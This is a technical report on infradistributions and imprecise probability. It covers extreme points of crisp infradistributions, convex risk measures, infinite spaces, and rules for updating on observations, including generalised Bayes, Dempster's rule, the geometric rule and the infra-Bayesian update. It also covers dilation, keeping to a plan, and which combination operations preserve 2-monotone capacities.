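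Mixtures of sharp infradistributions don't include every crisp infradistribution, because they are always infinitely monotone on events and some crisp infradistributions are not. One example is the capacity on three points that gives 0 to single points and 1/2 to pairs. Quaeghebeur and de Cooman found that it is the only extreme coherent lower probability on three points that is not sharp. To check that it is extreme, suppose it is a mixture of coherent lower probabilities v₁ and v₂. Both must give 0 to single points. So some distribution in the core of v₁ gives point 1 probability 0, and under that distribution the probabilities of {1, 2} and {1, 3} add up to 1. Hence v₁({1, 2}) + v₁({1, 3}) is at most 1. The same holds for any two pairs, and for v₂. In the mixture these sums are exactly 1, so they must be exactly 1 in v₁ and v₂ too. Every pair therefore has value 1/2 in both.

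Quaeghebeur and de Cooman work with lower probabilities of events, whereas infradistributions assign values to all gambles. The following argument, derived here, extends extremeness from events to gambles. Let v be an extreme coherent lower probability, let h be the lower expectation over its core, and suppose h is a mixture of crisp h₁ and h₂. On events, v is then a mixture of two coherent lower probabilities, which must both equal v because v is extreme. The credal sets of h₁ and h₂ therefore lie inside the core, so neither h₁ nor h₂ is below h on any gamble. Since their mixture is h, both equal h.

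Every extreme coherent lower probability yields an extreme crisp infradistribution. Of the 402 on four points, only 15 are sharp. The rest include the hypothesis about two coins with an unknown connection, so a better choice of prior could not break that hypothesis down into simpler ones.

Other extreme points, including the mean constraint, cannot be identified from event probabilities. Suppose its h is a mixture of crisp h₁ and h₂. The lower and upper means agree under h, so they must agree under h₁ and under h₂, since a gap in either would leave a gap in the average. Each single value also has lower probability 0 under h₁. So the credal set of h₁ contains a distribution that never yields 1, with a mean of at least 2, and one that never yields 3, with a mean of at most 2. Since every distribution in the set has the same mean, that mean is 2. The same holds for h₂, so both credal sets lie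 inside the original segment, and the argument ends as before.

The same proof works for any constraint that fixes the ratio of the probabilities of 1 and 3 at some positive number, not only one that puts the mean exactly in the middle. There are infinitely many such ratios, so the crisp class has infinitely many extreme points even with three outcomes, and mixing finitely many hypotheses cannot generate it. The comonotone additive class has far fewer extreme points. On three outcomes, each of its members is a mixture of the seven sharp infradistributions and the one for the capacity that assigns 1/2 to each pair. On four outcomes, 41 extreme points are enough.

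If we fix a finite list of gambles, the number of extreme points becomes finite again. *Characterizing the Set of Coherent Lower Previsions with a Finite Number* (Quaeghebeur, 2012) shows how to compute them. For example, with three outcomes and a list containing the tickets on single outcomes and the gambles (1, 1/2, 0) and (0, 2/3, 1), there are eight extreme points, and six of them are sharp. *Extreme lower previsions* (De Bock and de Cooman, 2014) treats the general case. According to Studený and Kroupa, it links the extreme points to indecomposable compact convex sets, which are roughly those that aren't Minkowski sums of differently shaped sets.

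### Outside the crisp class

Every row of the table gives a crisp infradistribution, so an infradistribution with even one minimal a-measure that has λ ≠ 1 or b > 0 does not come from any row.

When λ stays at 1 and b varies, the infradistribution is C-additive, and the closest match in the older literature is a *convex expectation*. Sun and Ji (2019), in *The Neyman-Pearson lemma for convex expectations*, define this as a monotone, convex functional ρ with ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for every constant c. If ρ is also continuous from below, it has the form

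ρ(X) = sup { E_P[X] − penalty(P) },

where P ranges over probability distributions. This is an upper expectation, so we change signs and set h(f) = −ρ(−f), which gives

h(f) = inf { E_P[f] + penalty(P) }.

The penalty is the number b of the a-measure (P, b). If ρ(0) = 0 and a suitable compactness condition holds, h is a C-additive infradistribution. The version of Ellsberg's urn with compensation has this form, and the compensation is the penalty. There, a bet on black has the same value as the same bet with ten times the prize, whereas under a Choquet integral the larger bet's value would have to be ten times as high.

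The same distinction exists in finance, where ρ(−X) is a *convex risk measure*. De Cooman and colleagues note that coherent risk measures, a stricter kind, are the negatives of exact functionals. With its sign changed, a C-additive infradistribution is therefore a convex risk measure, and a crisp one is a coherent risk measure.

Lehrer's concave integral for a coherent v is an example with λ above 1, because it minimises over all measures that meet the bounds, including those with total mass above 1. These measures form an unbounded set with finitely many corners. If we keep only the convex hull of the corners, the minimum stays the same for every f ≥ 0 and also exists for every other f. The resulting functional is a homogeneous infradistribution, but it isn't always crisp. In the earlier five-point example, where the integral gave 5/6 instead of 1, the minimising measure has masses 1/6,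 1/6, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 on points 1 to 5, which add up to 7/6. Because of this extra mass, adding a sure gain of 1 to a gamble can raise its value by more than 1.

We can relate cohomogeneous infradistributions to capacities by adding an extra outcome ∗ to X. The minimal points of these infradistributions satisfy b = 1 − λ, so if we give ∗ probability b, then λμ and b together make one probability distribution on the larger space. h(f) is then the lower expectation of the gamble that pays f on X and 1 on ∗. If the credal set on the larger space is the core of a 2-monotone capacity, we can still find h(f) by sorting, with n + 1 payoffs instead of n. The earlier example with λ between 1/2 and 1, on a single outcome x, becomes a belief function with mass 1/2 on {x} and 1/2 on {x, ∗}, so a payoff of c is worth c/2 + min(c, 1)/2.

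### Infinite spaces

On an infinite space, the ticket on an event is usually discontinuous, but we can approximate the ticket on a closed set C from above. Let v(C) be the infimum of h(f) over all continuous functions f that are nowhere below the ticket on C. If h is the expected value under a single distribution p, then v(C) is p(C), because a continuous function can fall from 1 on C to 0 within an arbitrarily small distance of C. If h is crisp, then v(C) is the infimum of p(C) over the credal set, because we can take the infima over functions and distributions in either order.

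Earlier we approximated from below, which works for open sets but can fail for closed ones. In the example h(f) = f(0), approximating from below gives the event {0} the value 0, while approximating from above gives 1, its actual probability.

The lower probability of a closed event is an infimum that may not be attained, even when the set of distributions is compact and convex. Let p_k put probability 1/k on the point 0 and the rest on the point 1/k. These distributions converge weakly to the point mass at 0. Their closed convex hull is compact, and every member gives {0} a positive probability, yet the lower probability of {0} is 0.

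The theorem about comonotone additivity still applies. De Cooman and colleagues prove it for any space of bounded functions that contains the constants and is closed under sums, multiples, maxima and minima, and the bounded continuous functions form such a space. They approximate events from below, but approximating from above gives the same Choquet integral. If s < t, a continuous function fits between the ticket on {f ≥ t} and the ticket on {f ≥ s}, so the value from above at height t is at most the value from below at height s. The two values can therefore differ only at heights where a decreasing function jumps, and there are at most countably many of these, too few to change the integral.

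Compact almost-support is a more serious obstacle. Consider the ε-contamination set of a distribution P on the real line. For any compact set C, let f be 0 everywhere, and let f′ be 0 on C and fall to −1 outside it. Then h(f) = 0, but h(f′) is at most −ε, because the contaminating mass can sit where f′ is −1. The functions agree on C and never differ by more than 1, so for tolerances below ε no compact set will do. On the set side, the contaminating mass can sit at 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it escapes to infinity without any limiting distribution. The total-variation ball fails for the same reason. Both neighbourhoods are standard in robust statistics, and neither is an infradistribution on the real line. (Huber and Strassen's theorem on robust tests needs a similar condition.)

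When a belief function comes from a random non-empty closed set S, we can derive from the definitions that the expected value of the infimum of f over S is an infradistribution if and only if S is compact with probability 1.

Suppose first that S is always compact. The non-empty compact subsets of a Polish space form a Polish space, and any probability distribution on a Polish space puts all but at most ε of its mass on some compact set. So S belongs to some fixed compact family of compact sets with probability at least 1 − ε. The union of that family is compact, and it contains S with at least the same probability. The values of two functions that agree on this union therefore differ by at most ε times the largest gap between the functions. Conversely, suppose S fails to be compact with probability δ > 0. Then for every compact set C, the probability that S is not contained in C is at least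 δ. A function that is 0 on C and falls steeply to −1 outside it has a value close to −δ or lower, so the condition fails.

The random interval from U to U + 0.1 passes this test. Contamination on the real line fails it, since S is then the whole line with probability ε.

Complete ignorance also takes more forms on infinite spaces. Quaeghebeur and de Cooman note that the extreme infinitely monotone lower probabilities give the value 1 to the members of a proper *filter* and 0 to everything else. A filter is a family of events closed under intersections and under passing to larger events, and it is proper if it excludes the empty event. On the natural numbers, the sets that leave out only finitely many numbers form a proper filter, whose lower expectation is the lower limit of f(n) as n grows. This lower expectation isn't an infradistribution, because it doesn't depend on the values of f on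 any finite set of numbers. On a compact space every proper filter gives a sharp infradistribution, because the lower expectation of a continuous function depends only on its values at the points that belong to the closure of every set in the filter.

We can repair the contamination set in several ways. We can confine the contaminating distribution Q to a bounded interval, which gives a mixture of a linear and a sharp infradistribution. We can add the points −∞ and +∞ to the line and allow only functions that have limits there. Or we can require that the average distance of Q from 0 is at most some number M. By Markov's inequality, Q then puts at most M/r of its mass at distance r or more from 0, so the mass can't escape to infinity.

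However, this last repair is a mean constraint, which the capacity only partly preserves. The event bounds for Q are those of a random interval [−R, R], where R is at least r with probability M/r for every r ≥ M. This interval is always compact, so the bounds define an infradistribution, but their core contains distributions with an infinite average distance from 0. If a loss equals the distance from 0, capped at 100M, its worst expected value is M under the mean constraint but M(1 + ln 100), or about 5.6M, under the event bounds.

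## Updating on an observation

Suppose an agent values gambles by their lower expectation over a credal set and then learns that an event B has happened. If the set contained a single distribution p, the agent would replace it with the conditional distribution p(·|B). When the set contains many distributions, they may assign B different probabilities, and the agent has to decide whether to give less weight to those that assigned it a low probability. Probability theory doesn't settle this, and people have proposed several rules.

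### Three rules for the same event

Let v be a 2-monotone capacity on a finite space, with conjugate v*. The table gives the lower probability of an event A after observing B under the three best-known updating rules. It also gives each rule's result for Ellsberg's urn after someone says that the ball is not yellow.

| Rule | Lower probability of A after B | Distributions it conditions | Red after "not yellow" |
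|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Bayes | v(A∩B) / (v(A∩B) + v*(Aᶜ∩B)) | The whole core | From 1/3 to 1 |
| Dempster's rule | (v(A∪Bᶜ) − v(Bᶜ)) / v*(B) | Those with the highest p(B) | Exactly 1/3 |
| Geometric rule | v(A∩B) / v(B) | Those with the lowest p(B) | Exactly 1 |

Augustin and Schollmeyer derive the third column from the fact that the nested events A∩B and B share a worst case and a best case.

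In the urn, black has probability t, so given "not yellow", red has probability (1/3)/(1/3 + t). Generalised Bayes keeps every t from 0 to 2/3. Dempster's rule keeps only t = 2/3, which means there are no yellow balls and the observation was certain. The geometric rule assumes there are no black balls, keeping only t = 0, the value that makes the observation least likely.

Dempster's rule is therefore a form of maximum likelihood. Augustin and Schollmeyer also describe a softer version, which they credit to Cattaneo. It conditions every distribution p for which p(B) is at least α times the highest value. With α = 1/2, the updated probability of red in the urn ranges from 1/3 to 2/3.

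If v is a belief function, Dempster's rule intersects every focal set with B and discards the empty intersections, while the geometric rule keeps only the focal sets that lie inside B. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Additive representations of non-additive measures and the Choquet integral* derives the geometric rule from ordinary Bayesian conditioning on a larger space whose points are events, and calls it the "optimistic" update. Gong and Meng's *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) instead calls Dempster's rule the optimist and the geometric rule the pessimist.

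Wagner (2013), in *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization*, compares the three formulas and notes that they give the same result when v(B) + v(Bᶜ) = 1, meaning that every distribution in the core assigns B the same probability. Otherwise they generally differ, and Wagner regards criteria for choosing between them as unfinished work. The infra-Bayesian update supplies one criterion, which is what the agent would have received if B had not happened.

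### The infra-Bayesian update

Let g be the payoff on the outcomes outside B, and write [f, g] for the gamble that pays f on B and g elsewhere. The updated infradistribution is

h_g(f) = ( h[f, g] − h[0, g] ) / ( h[1, g] − h[0, g] ).

Subtracting h[0, g] and dividing by the denominator restore the normalisation, so that the constant functions 0 and 1 have values 0 and 1. If h is the expected value under a single distribution, g cancels and the formula reduces to Bayes' rule. If h is only concave, the result can depend on g, because a payoff outside B may hedge a payoff inside it.

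The results below are derived in this report and connect this update to the rules in the table. Let h be the Choquet integral of v, and let f take values between 0 and 1.

If g = 0, then for every t > 0 the outcomes where [f, 0] pays at least t are {f ≥ t}∩B. Integrating over t gives

h_0(f) = ∫ v({f ≥ t}∩B) dt / v(B),

which is the Choquet integral of f for the geometric rule's capacity.

If g = 1, the outcomes where [f, 1] pays at least t are {f ≥ t}∪Bᶜ. Since h[0, 1] = v(Bᶜ) and h[1, 1] = 1,

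h_1(f) = ∫ ( v({f ≥ t}∪Bᶜ) − v(Bᶜ) ) dt / (1 − v(Bᶜ)),

which is the Choquet integral for Dempster's rule. Both capacities are again 2-monotone, because replacing A by A∩B or A∪Bᶜ preserves unions and intersections.

The restriction to values between 0 and 1 matters. In the urn with g = 0, a sure loss of 1 after "not yellow" has the value h(−1, −1, 0)/(1/3) = −3, where the payoffs are for red, black and yellow. On all bounded functions, g = 0 gives a homogeneous infradistribution and g = 1 a cohomogeneous one, and these match crisp infradistributions only on functions with values between 0 and 1.

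2-monotonicity matters too, because without it an update with g = 0 can take a crisp infradistribution out of the crisp class, even for payoffs between 0 and 1. For example, suppose an agent starts with the crisp infradistribution for a quantity that is 1, 2 or 3 and has mean 2, then learns that the quantity isn't 1. With g = 0, the update is min(2f(2), f(3)) for non-negative f. A gamble that pays nothing on 2 and 1/2 on 3 is worth 0. Adding a sure 1/2 raises its value to 1, but would raise it only to 1/2 if the update were crisp.

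### Values of g between 0 and 1

Now let g be a constant γ strictly between 0 and 1. Below height γ, the level sets of [f, γ] include all of Bᶜ, and above it they include none of it. Write D and G for the Choquet integrals under Dempster's rule and the geometric rule. Then

h_γ(f) = ( v*(B) D(min(f, γ)) + v(B) G(max(f − γ, 0)) ) / ( γ v*(B) + (1 − γ) v(B) ).

The update uses Dempster's rule for the part of the payoff below γ and the geometric rule for the part above, with different weights. After the update, a sure payoff c ≤ γ has value c·v*(B) divided by the denominator, which is more than c unless v(B) = v*(B). The result is therefore crisp only if all distributions in the core give B the same probability, and in that case g makes no difference.

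For the urn after "not yellow", the formula becomes

h_γ(f) = ( f(red) + 2 min(f(black), γ) ) / (1 + 2γ).

With γ = 1/2, a sure payoff of 1/2 is worth 3/4. The two informative a-measures have λ = 3/2 and b = 0, from the urn without yellow balls, and λ = 1/2 and b = 1/2, from the urn without black balls. In the second, the offset b is the (rescaled) value of the yellow branch.

The closest earlier work is Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993). It studies "f-Bayesian" rules, which rank gambles on B by completing each one with the same fixed payoff outside B and using the original preferences. Their f is the g above. Wang (2003) reports that they proved the updated preferences have the Choquet form again only if the unrealised event yields either the highest or the lowest possible payoff. For constant g, the formula for h_γ shows why, since an intermediate γ puts the switch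 between the two capacities in the middle of the payoff scale.

A payoff that is 1 on some part T of Bᶜ and 0 on the rest also works. The same level-set argument gives a 2-monotone capacity

v_T(A) = ( v((A∩B)∪T) − v(T) ) / ( v(B∪T) − v(T) ),

which is the geometric rule if T is empty and Dempster's rule if T is all of Bᶜ. An agent that holds a ticket on T and nothing else outside B should update this way.

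The agent can still use the sorting shortcut when the result of the update isn't crisp. It keeps the original v and computes h[f, g], h[0, g] and h[1, g] with one sort each, whatever g is.

### Generalised Bayes as a fixed point

No constant g reproduces generalised Bayes in general, but letting g depend on f does. If every distribution in the credal set gives B positive probability, the lower expectation of f after conditioning all of them is the number c that solves

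h[f, c] = c.

This follows because the expected value of [f, c] under p is c + p(B)(E_p[f|B] − c), so its minimum over p equals c exactly when c is the smallest value of E_p[f|B]. The argument works for any credal set. The agent in effect assumes that the payoff outside B equals the value of f given B. *A Rule For Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (2002) axiomatizes updating every prior by Bayes' rule, using a coherence condition between conditional and unconditional preferences.

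For a 2-monotone v and a ticket on A, the equation becomes c v(A∪Bᶜ) + (1 − c) v(A∩B) = c, whose solution is the formula in the table. In the urn, solving the equation gives c = 1/3 for the ticket on red. For the ticket on black, the equation is c = (2/3)c, so c = 0. Since black's lower probability is 0, red's upper probability is 1.

Many observations are noisy signals rather than sharp events. Suppose a sensor gives a signal with likelihood L, which is 1/2 if the ball is red, 1/4 if it is black and 1 if it is yellow. The posterior probability of A rises with the expected value of L on A and falls with its expected value on Aᶜ. It is therefore at most U/(U + W), where U is the upper Choquet integral of L restricted to A and W is the lower Choquet integral of L restricted to Aᶜ. For red, U = W = 1/6, so the upper bound is 1/2. The matching lower bound is 1/5, and both bounds are exact. Wasserman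 and Kadane (1990) prove in *Bayes' Theorem for Choquet Capacities* that, under conditions on the set of priors, their bound, a rational function of two Choquet integrals, is sharp if and only if the upper probability is 2-alternating.

The infra-Bayesian update handles the same signal by replacing [f, g] with Lf + (1 − L)g. With g = 0, the updated value is h(Lf)/h(L), which for the sensor and non-negative f equals (1/2)f(red) + min(f(black)/2, 2f(yellow)). This isn't a Choquet integral, because adding a sure 1/2 to a payoff of 1/2 on black alone raises its value from 0 to 3/4, whereas a Choquet integral would rise by exactly 1/2. The match with the geometric rule therefore holds for sharp events but does not extend to signals like this one. Computing h(Lf) still takes only one sort.

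### What conditioning preserves

Gong and Meng show that Dempster's rule and the geometric rule preserve monotonicity of every order. Generalised Bayes does too, but this is harder to prove because its denominator changes with A. *A new approach to updating beliefs* (Fagin and Halpern 2013, first circulated as an IBM report in 1989) proves it for belief functions. Wagner reports that Sundberg and Wagner extended the result to each finite order. Fagin and Halpern found the formula itself in several earlier papers that didn't cite each other, and in Dempster's 1967 article.

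The conditioned capacity can still describe too large a set. Jaffray (1992), in *Bayesian updating and belief functions*, warns that it characterises the set of conditioned distributions only under stringent conditions. For example, suppose a belief function on four outcomes puts mass 1/3 on each of {1}, {2, 4} and {3, 4}, and the agent learns that the outcome isn't 4. Every distribution in the original core gives outcome 1 probability 1/3 and outcomes 2 and 3 at most 1/3 each, so after conditioning, outcome 1 is still at least as probable as either of them.

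The lower probabilities after conditioning are 1/3 for {1}, 1/2 for {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and 0 for {2}, {3} and {2, 3}. They form a belief function, but its core is too large, as in Walley's football example. The core contains (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), where 2 is more probable than 1.

The enlarged core makes later updates less precise. Suppose the agent next learns that the outcome is 1 or 2. Conditioning the original capacity on {1, 2} gives outcome 1 a lower probability of 1/2. Conditioning the capacity already conditioned on "not 4" gives (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2) = 2/5. If the observations had come in the opposite order, the lower probability would have been 1/2, since "1 or 2" already implies "not 4". Fagin and Halpern describe this dependence on order and attribute it to the information lost at each step. An agent can avoid it by storing the original capacity and conditioning once on everything it has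 observed.

The infra-Bayesian update with a fixed g doesn't have this problem. Updating on B and then on C gives a rescaled and shifted version of the value of the gamble that pays f on B∩C and g elsewhere. Only one such version sends 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, so the result is the same as for a single update on B∩C. The geometric rule and Dempster's rule are the cases g = 0 and g = 1, so they commute too.

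Contamination sets escape Jaffray's problem. If we condition every distribution (1 − ε)P + εQ on an event B other than the whole space, we get the contamination set of P(·|B) with the new level

ε′ = ε / (ε + (1 − ε)P(B)).

Dempster's rule gives the same set, while the geometric rule gives P(·|B) with no contamination left. *Regular updating* (2011) starts instead with desirable conditions on updating, based on Jaffray's suggestions, and identifies the 2-monotone capacities that satisfy them, which form two contamination families. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey compare three update rules for a related family in which people may also give weight to the best outcome. Under the optimistic update and Dempster's rule, these people end up either fully optimistic or fully pessimistic.

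Updating on an improbable observation can also bring ε′ close to 1. For example, if P describes a sequence of fair coin tosses and ε = 0.1, then after ten tosses P(B) = 1/1024 and ε′ is about 0.99. The agent knows almost nothing about the eleventh toss, whatever the first ten were, because any particular sequence is far less probable under P than under a contaminating distribution that gives it probability 1.

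### Dilation

An interval is said to *dilate* if it gets wider whatever the agent learns. Gong and Meng illustrate this with an example from Andrew Gelman. Someone tosses a fair coin, and a boxer fights a wrestler. Nothing is known about who will win. A witness then reports whether exactly one of "the coin landed heads" and "the boxer won" is true. Under generalised Bayes, either answer changes the probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1.

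This looks like a strong objection to the rule. An agent that would pay 0.4 for a ticket on heads before the report would pay nothing after it, so it should be willing to pay up to 0.1 to avoid hearing the witness.

The other rules have problems too. In the three prisoners problem, one of A, B and C will be pardoned at random, and A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed. If A is to be pardoned, the guard may give either name, and we know nothing about how the guard chooses. If the guard names B, generalised Bayes changes A's chance of pardon from 1/3 to the interval from 0 to 1/2, Dempster's rule makes it exactly 1/2, and the geometric rule makes it 0. By symmetry, each rule gives the same answer if the guard names C.

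With Dempster's rule, A's chance therefore rises whatever the guard says, which exposes the rule's user to a *sure loss*. Someone who sells a ticket on A's survival for 0.4 beforehand, when they value it at 1/3, and buys it back for 0.45 afterwards, when they value it at 1/2, loses 0.05 for certain. Generalised Bayes can't cause this. If a distribution in the core gives A the lowest probability, that probability is an average of the distribution's conditional probabilities after each possible observation, so the updated lower bounds can't all be above the original one. The same argument shows that the intervals can't shrink after every possible observation.

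In Gong and Meng's view, whether dilation is a defect depends on what the interval is for. If it estimates some true probability, it's troubling to know in advance that data will make the estimate worse. If its ends are buying and selling prices, a wider interval only keeps the agent out of some bets, whereas sure loss is unacceptable. This seems right as a defence against incoherence, but the agent still misses any gains from the bets it doesn't take.

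Gong and Meng also explain the extra width. A's chance is 0 after the guard names B only if the guard never names B when free to choose, and it is 0 after the guard names C only if the guard never names C when free to choose. These conditions can't both hold, and when one of the chances is 0, the other is 1/2. Generalised Bayes uses a different worst distribution for each observation, so the dilated intervals, taken together, overstate the worst case across both observations.

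Another reply is that the right update depends on what the agent has learned. If the witness happened to see both results, any connection between them is possible and the wide interval is reasonable. If the witness knows that the coin decides the fight, the boxer's chance should become 1/2 and the coin should stay fair, which is what Dempster's rule gives. Augustin and Schollmeyer call the first use of an observation *focusing* and the second *revision*. Generalised Bayes only focuses, meaning that it applies the agent's existing knowledge to the case at hand without changing that knowledge.

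If A starts with the interval from 0 to 1, generalised Bayes leaves it there after any B with v(B) > 0, because v(A∩B) and v(Aᶜ∩B) are both 0. The geometric rule has the same limitation. Augustin and Schollmeyer point out that people who use generalised Bayes for learning must exclude extreme priors from the start, as Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model does for categorical data. Dempster's rule can narrow such an interval, but the prisoners example shows that the result may be wrong.

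### Keeping to a plan

Ellsberg's urn also shows why agents with credal sets can abandon their own plans. Bets I and II, on red and on black, both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Bets III and IV add yellow to each, so both pay 1 if it is yellow. The agent at first prefers red in the first pair and black in the second, but once it hears "not yellow", both pairs offer the same choice between red and black.

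Any rule that produces one ranking of red and black after "not yellow" must therefore contradict one of these preferences. Generalised Bayes assigns 1/3 to red and 0 to black, so an agent that holds bet IV and may exchange it for bet III will do so. This exchange lowers the value of the agent's plan from 2/3 to 1/3, so the agent would pay up to 1/3 in advance to have the option removed. The geometric rule leads to the same switch. Dempster's rule assigns 1/3 to red and 2/3 to black, which agrees with the preference in the second pair but reverses the one in the first.

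An infra-Bayesian agent uses g = 0 for the first pair and g = 1 for the second, and keeps to its plan in both. This holds in general because h_g(f) is h[f, g] rescaled and shifted by amounts that don't depend on f. After the observation, the agent therefore ranks the remaining options exactly as it ranked the complete plans before it.

Critics can object that the agent lets an event it knows didn't happen influence its choice. Two people who both know that the ball isn't yellow, and who face the same choice between red and black, may choose differently because one of them would have won on yellow. But an agent can't keep every desirable property. Wang cites a theorem by Epstein and Le Breton that updating must be Bayesian if dynamic consistency and all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle hold. Infra-Bayesian agents keep dynamic consistency and worst-case reasoning by letting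 unrealised branches affect their choices. In the implementation by Aryal and colleagues, g is the same function of the whole history that the agent uses to value its future, so the agent doesn't have to estimate g separately.

The value of g must come from the plan the agent actually follows. Consider again the person who sold a ticket on prisoner A's survival for 0.4. Keeping the 0.4 and never buying back has lower expectation 0.4 − 1/3, or about 0.067. If g reflects this plan, buying back for 0.45 after the guard names B lowers the worst case to about −0.083, so the person declines. But if g reflects a habit of buying back whenever the guard names C, then after the guard names B, declining gives about −0.083 and buying back gives a sure loss of 0.05, which looks like the better choice. Because updating can be consistent with a bad plan, the agent has to compare whole plans before the first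 observation.

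## Combining and chaining: which operations keep the structure

Exact formulas for lower probabilities usually need 2-monotonicity, so people usually assume it in practice, as *Independence with Lower and Upper Probabilities* (2013) remarks. But even if an agent's starting hypotheses are 2-monotone, the hypotheses it builds from them may not be. Destercke and Dubois warn that further processing can turn a simple model into one with no simple form. An infra-Bayesian agent does a lot of processing: it relabels outcomes, averages hypotheses under a prior, combines two hypotheses by allowing either or requiring both, and chains beliefs about one outcome with beliefs about the next.

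The table shows what happens to 2-monotone capacities and belief functions on finite spaces.

| Operation | Value of f | Keeps 2-monotone capacities and belief functions? |
|---|---|---|
| Pushforward along a map g | h(f∘g) | Yes |
| Pullback along a map g | h of the lowest f among the outcomes that g sends to each y | Yes |
| Mixture | w h₁(f) + (1 − w) h₂(f) | Yes |
| Union of credal sets | min( h₁(f), h₂(f) ) | No |
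| Intersection of credal sets | Highest h₁(f₁) + h₂(f₂) with f₁ + f₂ = f | No |
| Semidirect product | h of the function x ↦ K(x)(f(x, ·)) | Only under a condition derived below |

### Relabelling and averaging

Let g send each outcome in X to an outcome in Y, for example by merging black and yellow into "not red". The pushforward of v gives an event B in Y the value v(g⁻¹(B)), where g⁻¹(B) is the set of outcomes that g sends into B. Since g⁻¹ preserves unions and intersections, every monotonicity inequality for v also holds for the pushforward. For a function f on Y, the level sets of f∘g are the sets g⁻¹({f ≥ t}), so the new infradistribution is still a Choquet integral. For a belief function, the mass on each set A moves to g(A).

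Mixing preserves the structure. The monotonicity inequalities are linear in v, so a weighted average of two capacities satisfies any of these inequalities that both satisfy. The Choquet integral and the masses are also linear in v, so they average with the same weights.

A pullback goes the other way, from beliefs about Y to the least informative beliefs about X that agree with them. Suppose g maps X onto Y. For an event A in X, let A° be the set of all y whose preimage g⁻¹(y) lies in A. The pullback gives A the value v(A°). The monotonicity inequalities still hold because (A∩B)° = A°∩B° and (A∪B)° contains A°∪B°. The mass on a set C in Y moves to g⁻¹(C).

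### Either hypothesis, or both

The union of two credal sets represents an agent that allows for either hypothesis. It may not keep the structure, even when both hypotheses are ordinary distributions. The four-point capacity, which describes two fair coins that always match or always differ, comes from such a union. So does the mean constraint on a quantity in {1, 2, 3}, which combines "certainly 2" with "1 or 3 with equal chances" and whose lower expectation isn't a Choquet integral either. Sharp infradistributions are an exception, since the union of the sharp infradistributions for sets C₁ and C₂ is the sharp infradistribution for C₁∪C₂.

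The combination no longer comes from a single capacity, but this adds little computation, because the agent can sort once for each hypothesis and take the lower value. The same method works for a credal set of priors. If h₀ is the lower expectation over the priors, the combined value of f is h₀ applied to the list of values hᵢ(f). This gives a mixture when there is a single prior and a union when the prior is completely unknown.

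The intersection of two credal sets represents an agent that accepts both hypotheses. A distribution lies in the cores of both v₁ and v₂ exactly when it gives every event A at least max(v₁(A), v₂(A)), so the intersection is the core of the pointwise maximum of the two capacities. This core may be empty, and when it isn't, the maximum may still be lower than the best lower bound over the intersection. In the murder example, with the evidence read as lower probabilities, neither the witness nor the hair puts a positive lower bound on John's probability, but every distribution in the intersection gives him at least 0.4.

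Even a coherent maximum can fail to be 2-monotone. "The first toss is fair" is a belief function on pairs of tosses, with mass 1/2 on "heads first" and 1/2 on "tails first". "The second toss is fair" is another. Their maximum is the four-point capacity. The corresponding intersection of sets of probabilities contains every joint distribution with the given marginals, and infra-Bayesian theory calls this kind of intersection a *free product*.

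With only three outcomes, intersection preserves 2-monotonicity once we tighten the bounds, because every coherent lower probability on three points is 2-monotone. But an intersection of belief functions still need not be a belief function. The constraint that point 1 has probability at most 1/2 defines a belief function, and so do the same constraints on points 2 and 3. Together they give the capacity that is 0 on single points and 1/2 on pairs, which is not a belief function.

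Contamination sets, by contrast, can keep their form under intersection. On a finite space, the ε-contamination set of P consists of all p with p(x) ≥ (1 − ε)P(x) for every x. Intersecting two such sets means taking the larger bound at each point. If these bounds add up to some s < 1, the result is a contamination set with level 1 − s, centred on the bounds divided by s. Destercke, Montes and Miranda (2021), in *Processing Multiple Distortion Models*, study how neighbourhood models behave when people merge them or use them for several variables.

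For general 2-monotone capacities, an agent can compute the value of an intersection by searching for the split of f into f₁ + f₂ that maximises a concave quantity. Sorting f₁ and f₂ gives the value and slope of that quantity at any split. This takes more work than a single sort, but the agent doesn't have to list a constraint for every event.

### Chaining two stages

The semidirect product chains an infradistribution h over a first outcome x with a *kernel* K, which assigns to each x an infradistribution K(x) over a second outcome y. Its value is

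(h ⋉ K)(f) = h( x ↦ K(x)( y ↦ f(x, y) ) ).

The inner step finds the worst case for y at each x, and the outer step uses those values to find the worst case for x.

If h is an ordinary probability p and each K(x) is a belief function with masses m_x, the chained value is a weighted sum of minima, with mass p(x) m_x(B) on the set of pairs that have first outcome x and second outcome in B. The result is therefore a belief function. Chaining also gives a belief function if h is a belief function with masses m and each K(x) is sharp, with set C(x). In that case, the mass m(A) moves to the set of all pairs (x, y) with x in A and y in C(x).

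The order matters. Complete ignorance over {1, 2}, then a fair coin with sides a and b, has the value

min( (f(1a) + f(1b))/2, (f(2a) + f(2b))/2 ),

which is the four-point example. Tossing the coin first and leaving the number completely open afterwards gives

(1/2) min( f(1a), f(2a) ) + (1/2) min( f(1b), f(2b) ),

a belief function with mass 1/2 on each of two pairs.

These cases suggest the exact condition, which is derived here. Let h be the Choquet integral of a 2-monotone capacity v, and let every K(x) also be the Choquet integral of a 2-monotone capacity. Then h ⋉ K is a Choquet integral if and only if h gives a precise probability to every x whose K(x) is not sharp, meaning that v({x}) + v(X∖{x}) = 1 for each such x. If h and every K(x) come from belief functions, then h ⋉ K comes from a belief function under exactly the same condition.

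To show that the condition is sufficient, we split the first outcomes into two groups. Those with a non-sharp K(x) have fixed probabilities p(x), so they contribute a fixed weighted sum of Choquet integrals. For the others, the inner step takes the minimum of f over C(x), and the pullback argument shows that the monotonicity inequalities still hold. The sum of the two parts also satisfies these inequalities.

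For the converse, take an x with an imprecise probability and a non-sharp K(x). A 2-monotone capacity that takes only the values 0 and 1 is sharp, so some event B has a value β = v_x(B) strictly between 0 and 1. Let E₁ be the event "x, then B", and let E₂ be "x, then B, or any first outcome other than x". E₁ is part of E₂, so a Choquet integral would have to value the two tickets together at the sum of their separate values, which are

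β v({x}) and β + (1 − β) v(X∖{x}).

The two tickets together have inner value 2β at x and 1 everywhere else. Applying h to this function gives more than the sum of the separate values, by

min(β, 1 − β) · ( 1 − v({x}) − v(X∖{x}) ).

This is positive because x has an imprecise probability. The worst case for E₁ makes x as unlikely as possible, while the worst case for E₂ makes x as likely as possible, so no distribution is worst for both.

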